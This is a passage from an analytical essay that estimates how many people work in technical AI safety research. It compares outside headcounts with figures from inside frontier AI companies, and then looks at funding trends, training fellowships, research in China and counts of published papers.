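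McAleese agreed, and said he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of someone who calls themselves a language-model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count would leave this person out, though they should count as perhaps half an FTE. He said he might add an "Other" category to correct for this, but the revised table doesn't have one.

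The same critic said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. Only one row in the technical table is clearly Chinese, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. An English-language search starting from the safety community's own websites would tend to miss such groups. Another commenter thought that dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese replied that he hadn't come across the ones the commenter named and would work on adding them.

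The count can also be wrong about organisations on the list. McAleese's figure for CHAI was 10, while the insider's was 18. CHAI's website includes people who don't work on safety, as a commenter had already pointed out in 2022, so an outsider has to guess which names to leave out. Readers also thought McAleese's numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were low, and he accepted that he could be underestimating companies that had grown so quickly.

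One commenter estimated the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022, McAleese put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, but in 2025 he put it at more than 100. If each update adds people who had already been working on safety for years, the current list must also be missing people. The commenter suggested that the 2025 count was too low by 50% to 100%. If that means the true number was 1.5 to 2 times the count, there were about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

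McAleese said he revised the estimates because he had added organisations, which fits the commenter's argument, and because he had changed the growth model, which doesn't. For 2016, the change of model seems to explain the whole difference. If every organisation grows in a straight line from zero, as in the 2022 model, both tables give about 25 researchers in 2016. The rise from under 50 to over 100 therefore can't be used to estimate how many people he had missed.

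The 20 organisations he left out in 2022 are better evidence for the commenter's view. At their 2025 sizes, they would have added 143 researchers to the 277, or 52%. If each started with 1 FTE and grew linearly, they had about 52 FTEs in 2022, which would add 19%. The real addition would be a bit smaller in either case, since the "Other" category already included some of these people, such as MATS participants.

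If the 2025 list misses the same share, the true number is between about 720 and 920. But this calculation leaves out any group that McAleese missed in both years, and his method is especially likely to miss academics and Chinese groups twice. An undercount of 50% is therefore quite plausible. An undercount of 100% would mean he had missed around 600 technical FTEs, many of them presumably at universities. That is conceivable if the definition includes everyone whose research bears on the risks from advanced AI, but it would be surprising if the definition includes only people who say that they aim to reduce those risks.

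### Counts by research area

McAleese also assigned each organisation in the 2025 table to a research area. The largest category is "miscellaneous technical AI safety research", with 190 active FTEs, followed by interpretability with 122, model evaluations with 100, and large language model safety with 82. He writes that language-model safety is one of the top three areas by FTEs, but his table has more FTEs in evaluations, mainly because of the AI Security Institute.

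The table assigns each organisation to only one category, which makes its totals for research areas much less reliable than its overall total. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs as interpretability, although the company also has teams for alignment, control and testing models for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind has a well-known interpretability team, but all its FTEs are in the miscellaneous category. Control has only 11 FTEs, 10 of them at Redwood Research, because the table counts everyone who works on control at larger organisations in other categories.

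Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) starts from the research itself, dividing the field into about 70 research agendas, or groups of papers and people with similar methods or aims. It estimates the number of FTEs for 63 of them, often as a wide range such as 10 to 50. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and don't explain how they made these estimates.

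The ranges sum to between 1,140 and 2,870 FTEs, counting "100+" as 100. This total excludes what the review calls iterative alignment, improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs, which is done mostly by the ordinary training teams at AI companies. Arb Research estimates that work at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". It is debatable whether these people belong to the safety field, since their work overlaps with capabilities research.

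| Area | McAleese (active FTEs) | Arb Research (sum of agendas) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 384–934 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 100 | 361–690 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 20–70 |
| Control | 11 | 5–50 |
| Aligning multiple AI systems | 11 | 20–25 |

The sums in the right-hand column are not headcounts, and they are probably not true FTEs either, because people can appear under several agendas, according to the review's *Methodology* page. For example, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have identical lists of ten names, including Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David Chalmers, and each has an estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. Adding the two estimates gives 60 to 120, but both could easily cover much the same people. Interpretability has 14 agendas in the review and control has one, so repetition inflates the interpretability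 total much more.

The two sources would agree on a total of 604 if the review counted the average researcher in full under somewhere between two and five agendas. That seems believable for interpretability, where the same people often work on several closely related methods, but less believable for the field as a whole. The review is therefore weak evidence that McAleese's count is too low. It is weak because nobody knows how much the agendas overlap, and the low end of the review's range is 1,140 people only if nobody was counted under more than one agenda.

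The counts agree better on theory, where the numbers are small. McAleese has 8 active FTEs in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agency are, and another 4 at the Alignment Research Center. Together they make up 2% of his total. Arb Research gives numbers for eight theoretical agendas, not including agent foundations, that add up to between 14 and 73. Theoretical work is close to what Nguyen and Barnett had in mind when they wrote that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. By either count, they were right that it is a tiny part of the field, at least if practical work on current models is excluded.

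The review also says that the field is growing by around 20% a year, which is close to McAleese's 21%, but it gives no calculation or source. The two figures aren't fully independent. McAleese co-wrote the previous edition with technicalities, Stag and others (2024), some of whom use forum names, so the review's figure may have come from him.

The number of links in the review isn't a reliable measure of the field's growth either. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and Arb Research's explanation is that "We looked harder and the field has grown." The increase between McAleese's two lists has the same two causes, but his rows include names and founding dates, which make it possible to estimate how much of the increase came from looking harder.

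## Safety staff inside the frontier AI companies

McAleese's 2025 list gives 40 FTEs to Anthropic, 30 to Google DeepMind and 15 to OpenAI. All three are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general models. Together they make up only 14% of his technical total, but their figures are probably the most likely to be badly wrong. A small institute usually names all its researchers on a web page, but the frontier companies don't publish a safety headcount. Some of their staff have titles like "member of technical staff", which don't show whether they make models more capable or study how models fail.

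Safety staff would be hard to count even with access to personnel files, because safety work is spread over many teams that also do other things. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that studies the risks of AI models but also designs the persona of the company's assistant, Claude, a task that is partly product work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a separate group that tests what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and builds prototype defences. Anthropic also says that many of the safety goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap need people from many departments.

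Google DeepMind's main group for work on existential risk is its AGI Safety and Alignment Team. In 2024, this team did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for severe risks. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that this work has since spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". Their example is probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect things like misuse. Interpretability researchers worked on the probes, but putting them into Google's products meant changing many parts of its infrastructure. The engineers who made those changes might count as safety staff for a few weeks, or not at all.

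### The Glass.ai estimate

For her March 2026 column, which Mint also published, Olson asked the companies how many people they had working on safety. They declined to say, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to investigate. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Together, the four companies had more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, and the column gives no separate figures for the other three companies.

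Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including people who align AI systems with human values, keep the systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also looked for relevant people with generic job titles, participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for finding flaws), and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Bug bounty participants are often not employees, and short-term fellows add little to an FTE count. So the 373 is best read as a broadly defined headcount, even though Olson describes the people as working full time.

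Olson acknowledges that the crawl probably missed some people too. Glass.ai could only find a "member of technical staff" who works on safety if a profile, paper or news article mentioned the work. This makes the method worse for comparing companies than for estimating their combined total, because a company whose employees write vague profiles will seem to care less about safety.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own figures. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team working on safety across the company. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that all its key teams work on safety, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is to reduce risks from advanced AI.

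The companies would like the public to believe a higher number, but they may be right, since a crawl of public pages is more likely to undercount safety staff than to overcount them. Anthropic could count the "people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI", and without its count nobody outside can tell whether the number is 150 or 500. Olson suggests that the lack of published figures may mean safety isn't the priority the companies claim it is. This seems like weak evidence, since she points out that the companies are also secretive about how they develop their models and what data they use.

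### Figures from people inside

Google DeepMind's safety team has said more about its size than the other companies' teams. In August 2024 it reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which means it had nearly doubled in about 20 months:

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

In reply to a reader's question, a team member said that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted as part of the team. Given the team's growth rates, that implies 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. The rates were calculated using one fixed but arbitrary boundary, and the team member expected other boundaries to give similar rates. They are better evidence of growth than two outside counts made with different lists. They also show a real increase in technical safety researchers at the company, though some of the new staff may have come from other safety organisations.

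The range of 30 to 50 left out people working on present-day safety or on adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick). Much of that work belongs to a sister team, Gemini Safety, though the two teams are not sharply divided. Google DeepMind also publishes little about its practical safety work, which is mostly getting existing techniques to work in products, so outside estimates based on publications tend to miss the people who do it. Shah and Farquhar's 2026 update has no new headcount or growth rate.

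The best-known figure for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024. He estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that about 16 were left by August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight who had gone, including the co-founder John Schulman. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned in May. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

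Kokotajlo knew the group well, but he had been gone for four months when he gave the estimate. It covered departures from an existing group of about 30, and he didn't say how many people OpenAI had hired since. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. This is probably Kokotajlo's estimate, but without the restriction to AGI safety it seems to cover everyone who worked on safety there.

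The field lost fewer researchers than OpenAI did. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company focused on safe AI. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left, but some of its remaining members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. A count of safety teams would have dropped by one, although those people were still doing much the same research.

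### Why the estimates differ

Glass.ai's estimate of 373 is more than four times the 85 FTEs in McAleese's three rows. The gap must come partly from Glass.ai's broader definition, partly from people McAleese missed, and partly from hiring in the six months between the two estimates.

Hiring matters most at Anthropic, which has grown very quickly. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206% on the previous year. Revenue per employee over 12 months rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. These figures give a rough idea of how many people worked there:

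2025: $33 billion ÷ 13.06 ÷ $1.4 million ≈ 1,800 employees

2026: $33 billion ÷ $6.6 million = 5,000 employees

Both results are a little low, because they come from dividing nine months of revenue by a 12-month rate, but they suggest that the company nearly tripled in a year. If its safety staff grew at the same pace, 40 people in September 2025 would have become about 67 by March 2026. For Google DeepMind and OpenAI, growth of 39% a year, the rate Google DeepMind's team reported for 2023, would turn 45 people into 53 over the same six months.

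McAleese's estimate for Google DeepMind also gives some idea of how many people he missed. He put its safety staff at 30 in 2025. A year earlier, the team itself had considered 30 the bottom of the defensible range, and one reader of his post thought the team had more than 40 people. If the correct figure under his definition was between 40 and 60, his estimate was too low by a factor of 1.3 to 2, and his estimates for the other companies may have been too low by a similar factor.

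| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, September 2025 | 40 | 45 |
| With six months of growth | 67 | 53 |
| Also corrected for missed staff | 89–133 | 71–106 |
| Glass.ai, March 2026 | 119 | 254 (includes xAI) |

On these assumptions, growth and missed staff could explain the whole gap at Anthropic. But Glass.ai was also trying to count security staff and fellows. If 119 is about right for the narrow definition, it must be too low for the broad one, which would fit Anthropic's objection.

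At the other companies, the same corrections leave roughly 150 to 185 people unexplained. Some work at xAI, but most probably work on product safety or security at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and McAleese didn't try to count those staff. The correction for missed staff comes from a single company, so this only roughly separates the effects of definition and method. Separating them properly would require Glass.ai's list of names, with a description of what each person does.

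Correcting McAleese's company rows for missed staff would add between 28 and 85 FTEs to his field-wide total of 604. Replacing those rows with Glass.ai's number would bring the total to 892, but that would combine a broad headcount for the companies with a narrow FTE count for everyone else.

### Transfers and reassignments in 2026

Several staff moves reported in 2026 changed the number of technical safety researchers by at most one. In January, Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Leike. At OpenAI she had led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. A broad count would include her both before and after the move. A narrow count might exclude her at OpenAI, because her work there was about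 present-day products, but include her at Anthropic because of the team she joined, making it seem that the field had gained a researcher.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). His resignation reduced the company's count of safety staff by one, but it reduced the field's count only if he stopped doing safety research.

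OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* describes a memo in which Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, a vice president in charge of both research and safety. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could pose catastrophic risks, and had moved senior members to other teams. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. On either account, the people who moved would still be doing similar work. But the change could make later estimates less accurate,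 because outsiders can find a named team more easily than a few specialists spread across several larger teams.

The largest move was at Anthropic, which temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this as part of a company-wide effort that began in early April. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent three months on it, they contributed about 38 FTEs:

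150 × 3/12 = 37.5

That is nearly as much as a year's work by the 40 FTEs McAleese estimates for safety research at Anthropic, but hardly any of it was technical safety research. Among other things, the effort reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), set stricter limits on network traffic, and better isolated the environments in which models run. This may well make a catastrophe less likely, for example by making a dangerous model harder to steal, but most of it is ordinary computer security. Since Glass.ai's definition of safety staff includes security, a crawl in May could have found about twice as many safety staff at Anthropic as the March crawl did, and a crawl in August could have found that most of the increase had disappeared.

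Some researchers also moved from training models to working on safeguards and security during the same period. Those who developed new safeguards were arguably technical safety researchers for a while, but Anthropic hasn't said how many there were.

Another group did work close to alignment without changing jobs. In April, Anthropic froze its production training environments (the tasks on which models practise and earn rewards) for about a month, partly because flawed tasks can teach a model to cheat. It asked the people who had built the environments to test and fix them, and flagged more than 10% of them. Anthropic thinks this work may have prevented worse misbehaviour in its models. A count based on teams would classify these people as capabilities staff, even during the freeze.

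## Funding and the supply of researchers

Foundations usually publish the recipients and amounts of their grants, whereas AI companies don't publish how many safety researchers they employ. Funding records can therefore provide a rough check on the headcounts. But estimators still have to decide what counts as safety, and a field can receive much more money without gaining many more researchers.

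### Annual estimates

80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million went towards reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. For earlier years, the most careful source is Sebastian Farquhar's guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. In 2014, almost all of this work took place at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which spent $1.75 million between them. In 2016, more than 50 organisations had safety programmes and the total was $6.56 million.

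Farquhar tried to count money in the year organisations spent it. For example, the Future of Life Institute awarded a round of grants in 2015, but he assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. His totals include strategy, outreach and rationality training. They also include safety research at companies, using a very rough estimate of $300,000 per researcher.

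Most later figures count grants when the funder awards them. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post built on a table of 323 events, gives annual totals for technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. These totals rose to $43.2 million in 2017 and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. But $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI for general support, so it's debatable how much of that grant paid for safety research.

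Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (which includes training new researchers), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Other estimates try to cover several funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what each of 11 funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models future donations from a baseline of $220 million for 2025. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, puts Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year.

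| Year | Estimate | Source | Work covered | Awarded or spent | Company or government spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75M | AI Impacts | Technical and strategy | Spent | No company spending |
| 2015 | $3.28M | AI Impacts | Technical, strategy, outreach | Spent | Companies, roughly |
| 2016 | $6.56M | AI Impacts | Technical, strategy, outreach | Spent | Companies, roughly |
| 2017 | $10.5M (forecast) | AI Impacts | Technical, strategy, outreach | Spent | Companies, roughly |
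| 2017 | $43.2M | *A genealogy of AI safety* | Technical | Awarded | No, one foundation |
| 2020 | About $50M | 80,000 Hours | Technical and governance | Spent | Unclear |
| 2021 | $81.7M | *A genealogy of AI safety* | Technical | Awarded | No, one foundation |
| 2024 | $168M | Coefficient Giving | Technical, security, fieldbuilding | Awarded | No, one foundation |
| 2025 | $220M | Chuzeville | "Strict" AI safety | Unclear | No |
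| 2025 | $351M | Coefficient Giving | Technical, security, fieldbuilding | Awarded | No, one foundation |
| 2025 | About $550M (sum of rows) | *AI safety funder bulletin* | All AI safety | Mostly awarded | No |
| 2026 | $250M–$600M | ChinaTalk | AI safety in the West | Unclear | No |
| 2026 | Over $1B (expected) | Coefficient Giving | Technical, security, fieldbuilding | Awarded | No, one foundation |
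| 2026 | About $1.8B (sum of rows) | *AI safety funder bulletin* | All AI safety | Mostly awarded | OpenAI's foundation only |

The table can't show a growth rate because its rows use different definitions. Measured to the 80,000 Hours figure for 2020, growth is about 68% a year from Farquhar's forecast for 2017 and 5% a year from Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants. The only recent series with one definition is Coefficient Giving's record of its own grants, which doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. That series covers only one foundation, and this foundation is large enough to dominate the total.

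The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of 2.5, and Coefficient Giving alone reports more than Chuzeville's baseline for all philanthropy. Chuzeville probably leaves out much of the security and fieldbuilding work. The *AI safety funder bulletin* overcounts, since it includes policy work and counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Some of its figures for 2026 are also bold extrapolations. It gets $350 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, for example, by doubling the increase in the first half of the year.

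Its estimate of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, $35 million in 2025, is better informed. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which classified all 89 recommended organisations using their websites, gives a total of $34 million, of which about $29 million (86%) went to AI. But the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, include liability laws and limits on the speed of AI development, so technical researchers received only part of this money.

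OpenAI's foundation makes the 2026 total harder to interpret. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley. For 2026, the foundation promised at least $1 billion across all causes. The *AI safety funder bulletin* guesses that $250 million of this will go to AI safety, but the foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biological threats and protections for young users.

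Government spending is missing from nearly every row. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million for ARIA, a British research funding agency, but these totals cover several years. The post also claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is probably wrong because it must have missed most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Its itemised grants for 2024 to mid-2026 add up to about $335 million from all sources, whereas Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $519 million for 2024 and 2025 alone.

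Governments and companies also pay into the same funds. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes a £27 million fund for alignment research, run by the AI Security Institute, with an initial 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, so adding the fund's budget to OpenAI's donations would count that amount twice.

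### Spending per researcher

Dividing the 80,000 Hours figure for 2020 by Vox's 50 full-time technical researchers gives an implausible result:

$50 million ÷ 50 = $1 million per researcher

The $50 million paid for governance work, support staff, offices and computing as well as technical research, while Vox counted only technical researchers. If three quarters of the money went to technical work, matching the technical share of Hilton's headcount, the result is still $750,000 per researcher.

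The rest of the mismatch probably comes from Vox's number being too low. Working backwards from McAleese's 277 researchers in 2022, at his growth rate of 28% a year, gives about 169 in 2020:

$37.5 million ÷ 169 ≈ $222,000 per researcher

According to Farquhar, MIRI had 7 research fellows at the end of 2016 and a budget of $1.75 million, or $250,000 per researcher including overheads.

The same division for 2025 gives higher figures. McAleese counted 604 technical FTEs, of whom 85 worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which pay their own staff. Divided among the other 519, Chuzeville's $220 million comes to $424,000 each, and Coefficient Giving's $351 million to $676,000. Research may have become more expensive, but some of the money was for later years, and some went to people McAleese didn't count.

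### Why more money need not mean more researchers

Part of a budget increase can go to higher pay instead of more staff. In 2024, METR advertised a research scientist job at $158,000 to $365,000. By August 2026, the top salary in its adverts was $503,000, 38% higher. The roles may differ, but an organisation that raised all its salaries by that much would need 38% more salary money to keep the same staff. Coefficient Giving encourages higher pay to some extent, because it wants the organisations it funds to compete with AI companies for researchers.

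Computing costs vary even more. Fellows at MATS receive $1,250 a week to live on and $2,000 a week for computing, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). A theorist costs far less than an experimentalist on the same stipend, so a shift towards experiments raises spending even if the number of researchers stays the same. Some computing doesn't appear in funding data. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR takes no money from the major AI companies but gets free credits from them.

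Grants that last several years make commitments run ahead of spending. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million for the research organisation Epoch AI over three years, which is about $23 million a year. If the foundation spread all its commitments from 2024 onwards evenly over three years, the amount available to spend in 2026 would be:

($168 million + $351 million + $1,000 million) ÷ 3 ≈ $506 million

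That is about half of what it expects to commit that year. New organisations widen the gap because they need time to hire. Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The whole amount counts as committed, regardless of how many researchers Resolution has hired.

Different sources can also report the same support as different amounts. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, while Coefficient Giving mentions more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure could be about one year's share of the larger one. Adding recipients' announcements to funders' announcements can count the same money twice. The research organisation FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over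 $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose totals presumably contain much of that money.

Companies' internal spending is probably the largest omission. Suppose a safety researcher at a frontier company costs $600,000 a year in pay and overheads, twice what Farquhar assumed for 2016. McAleese's 85 FTEs would then cost $51 million a year, and Glass.ai's broader group of 373 people would cost about $224 million, roughly the same as Chuzeville's baseline for all philanthropy. Neither figure includes computing. When a researcher moves from a non-profit to a company, grant-funded spending may fall even though the field still has the same number of people. Farquhar's spending total instead rose when several researchers joined Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because he counted company costs. He warned that such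 a move could increase a researcher's apparent cost about tenfold.

### Whether money or people is the constraint

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR was short of talent rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays the interview and reports that METR had about 35 employees at the time. A Chinese account, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that Barnes would ideally like a team many times larger. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage already limited which questions the organisation could study.

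METR's size fits this account. McAleese estimated that METR had 31 FTEs in September 2025, only a few more than almost a year earlier. METR has since reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, or $2 million per employee. It could pay for many more researchers if it found people it wanted to hire.

A shortage of researchers can partly be a shortage of money, since higher pay might attract more people. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its salaries were close to those at AI companies but came without shares. Someone at a fast-growing company might therefore have to give up far more than a salary to join. He also thought that clear regulation could persuade more company employees to move. That would help METR, but the field would not grow if those employees already worked on safety.

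Coefficient Giving agrees that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also says that it rejects many proposals, including good ones, and that its work is limited mainly by staff time. So a capable researcher can fail to get a grant even when the foundation has plenty of money. Independent researchers may find it especially hard to get funding. The Long-Term Future Fund gives small grants to individuals and new projects, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the fund gives only about $3 million, is in a transitional period and may pay late.

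The shortage of people could worsen if donations from AI wealth arrive all at once. In Chuzeville's main scenario, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of that. About $20 billion goes unused by 2032, and the field can't absorb a full year's funding until 2033. These numbers depend on assumptions about company valuations, donors and the field's capacity, and Chuzeville calls the model a scenario rather than a forecast. Coefficient Giving already expects to commit more in 2026 than the field can use in 2028 under the model. Either the model defines safety much more narrowly than Coefficient Giving does, or its estimate of capacity is too low, or some of the new grants will go unspent for a while.

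The wave of funding may also be smaller than donors expect. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that major donors such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna is Coefficient Giving's main funder, have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. Moskovitz's known direct exposure was small. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated the couple's stake in Anthropic at $500 million, compared with about $21 billion in his personal fortune and their foundation. The stake has probably grown since, and their other investments could also fall in an AI crash. Multi-year grants would protect researchers' jobs for a time, but new hiring would probably slow quickly.

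### Training fellowships

Fellowships offer newcomers a few months of paid research or training, usually with an experienced mentor. Applications to them show that many people want to enter the field. cleverhack cites acceptance rates of around 3% to 10% at selective full-time programmes and about 1.6% at Anthropic's. Anthropic's programme had more than 2,000 applicants, which implies about 32 places or more.

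| Programme | Length | Pay | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional 6 to 12 months more | $1,250 a week | Over 100 a year |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Up to 30 a year |
| Anthropic Fellows | – | $2,100 a week | About 32, from the acceptance rate |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | – |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | – |

The low acceptance rates don't contradict Barnes, because METR wouldn't necessarily hire the rejected applicants. The rates suggest that the shortage is mainly of experienced researchers, including those who could supervise others. More money can pay for more fellowship places fairly quickly, but a new fellow may need years to become a good mentor.

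Data on what fellows do after their fellowships are poor. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that 78% of MATS alumni work in alignment and that over 40% of Anthropic's fellows get full-time jobs at the company. The site is machine-written, and the same page puts Coefficient Giving's 2024 spending on AI safety at about $50 million, less than a third of the foundation's own figure. The two spending figures might differ in scope, but the employment figures need a better source before anyone relies on them.

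If the MATS figures are right and the programme takes 100 fellows a year, about 78 of them would go on to work in alignment. If the technical field kept growing by 30%, it would gain about 181 FTEs in the year after McAleese's 2025 count, and MATS could account for up to 43% of that growth. The true share is probably much lower, because some fellows already worked on safety and others would have entered the field without the programme. During the programme, 100 fellows for 12 weeks amount to only about 23 FTEs, close to the 20 that McAleese counted for MATS.

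### Chinese safety research

Money seems to be a more basic constraint in China. ChinaTalk reports that independent safety organisations there have almost no funding. The writer met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on safety full time, but they had few ways to do so apart from an underfunded doctoral route and a small number of jobs, and people expected them to find an ordinary job eventually.

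Funding is scarce even though China has 539 billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, and most donations go to established causes such as health and education. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to accept government supervision and puts their work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so supporting an independent group with unusual ideas about the dangers of AI would be risky for a donor.

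Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A separate 2016 law on overseas non-profits requires them to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Many Chinese non-profits used to get 80–90% of their money from abroad, but in the years after the law passed they came to get that share from domestic sources. So a large increase in American philanthropy might do little for researchers in China.

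State-backed institutions do most of the safety work in China. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme but also develops its own models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also trains models to make them more capable. Because these institutions' budgets also fund competing priorities, Chinese spending on safety is about as hard to measure as spending inside a frontier company. Researchers are also hard to count. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of other countries' safety institutes, launched in February 2025 as a network of people already employed at places such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy. Listing it as a separate organisation would count those people twice.

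## Published papers and output per researcher

Papers are the easiest output of technical safety research to count, and their number has grown much faster than any estimate of the workforce. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,182 on AI safety, more than half of which appeared in 2025.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
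|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society. Silva and Oduro wanted to show that safety research overlooks harm to Black communities, not to measure productivity, so they used the definition of safety in AI companies' own risk policies. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They put research on discrimination and most research on privacy in an ethics category, and research on the robustness of narrower systems in a reliability category.

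A language model read every title and abstract and kept 3,172 papers as possible safety research. A longer set of questions was then used to remove papers in which safety was not central. To check the labels, the authors ran a different model on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of screening decisions, but on only 85% of decisions about whether safety was central. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for screening and 0.46 for centrality. One author then labelled the disputed papers by hand and agreed with the first model in 29 of the 34 disagreements about centrality.

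The judgement about centrality affects the growth rate a lot. Silva and Oduro note that the screened share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share every year, and conclude that the upward trend doesn't depend on how inclusive the screening was. That seems right, but a constant gap in percentage points means the screened papers grew by a smaller factor. Adding 1.5 points to each year's share gives about 320 papers in 2023 and 1,580 in 2025, a fivefold increase, while the final counts grew eightfold.

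### How search terms change the count

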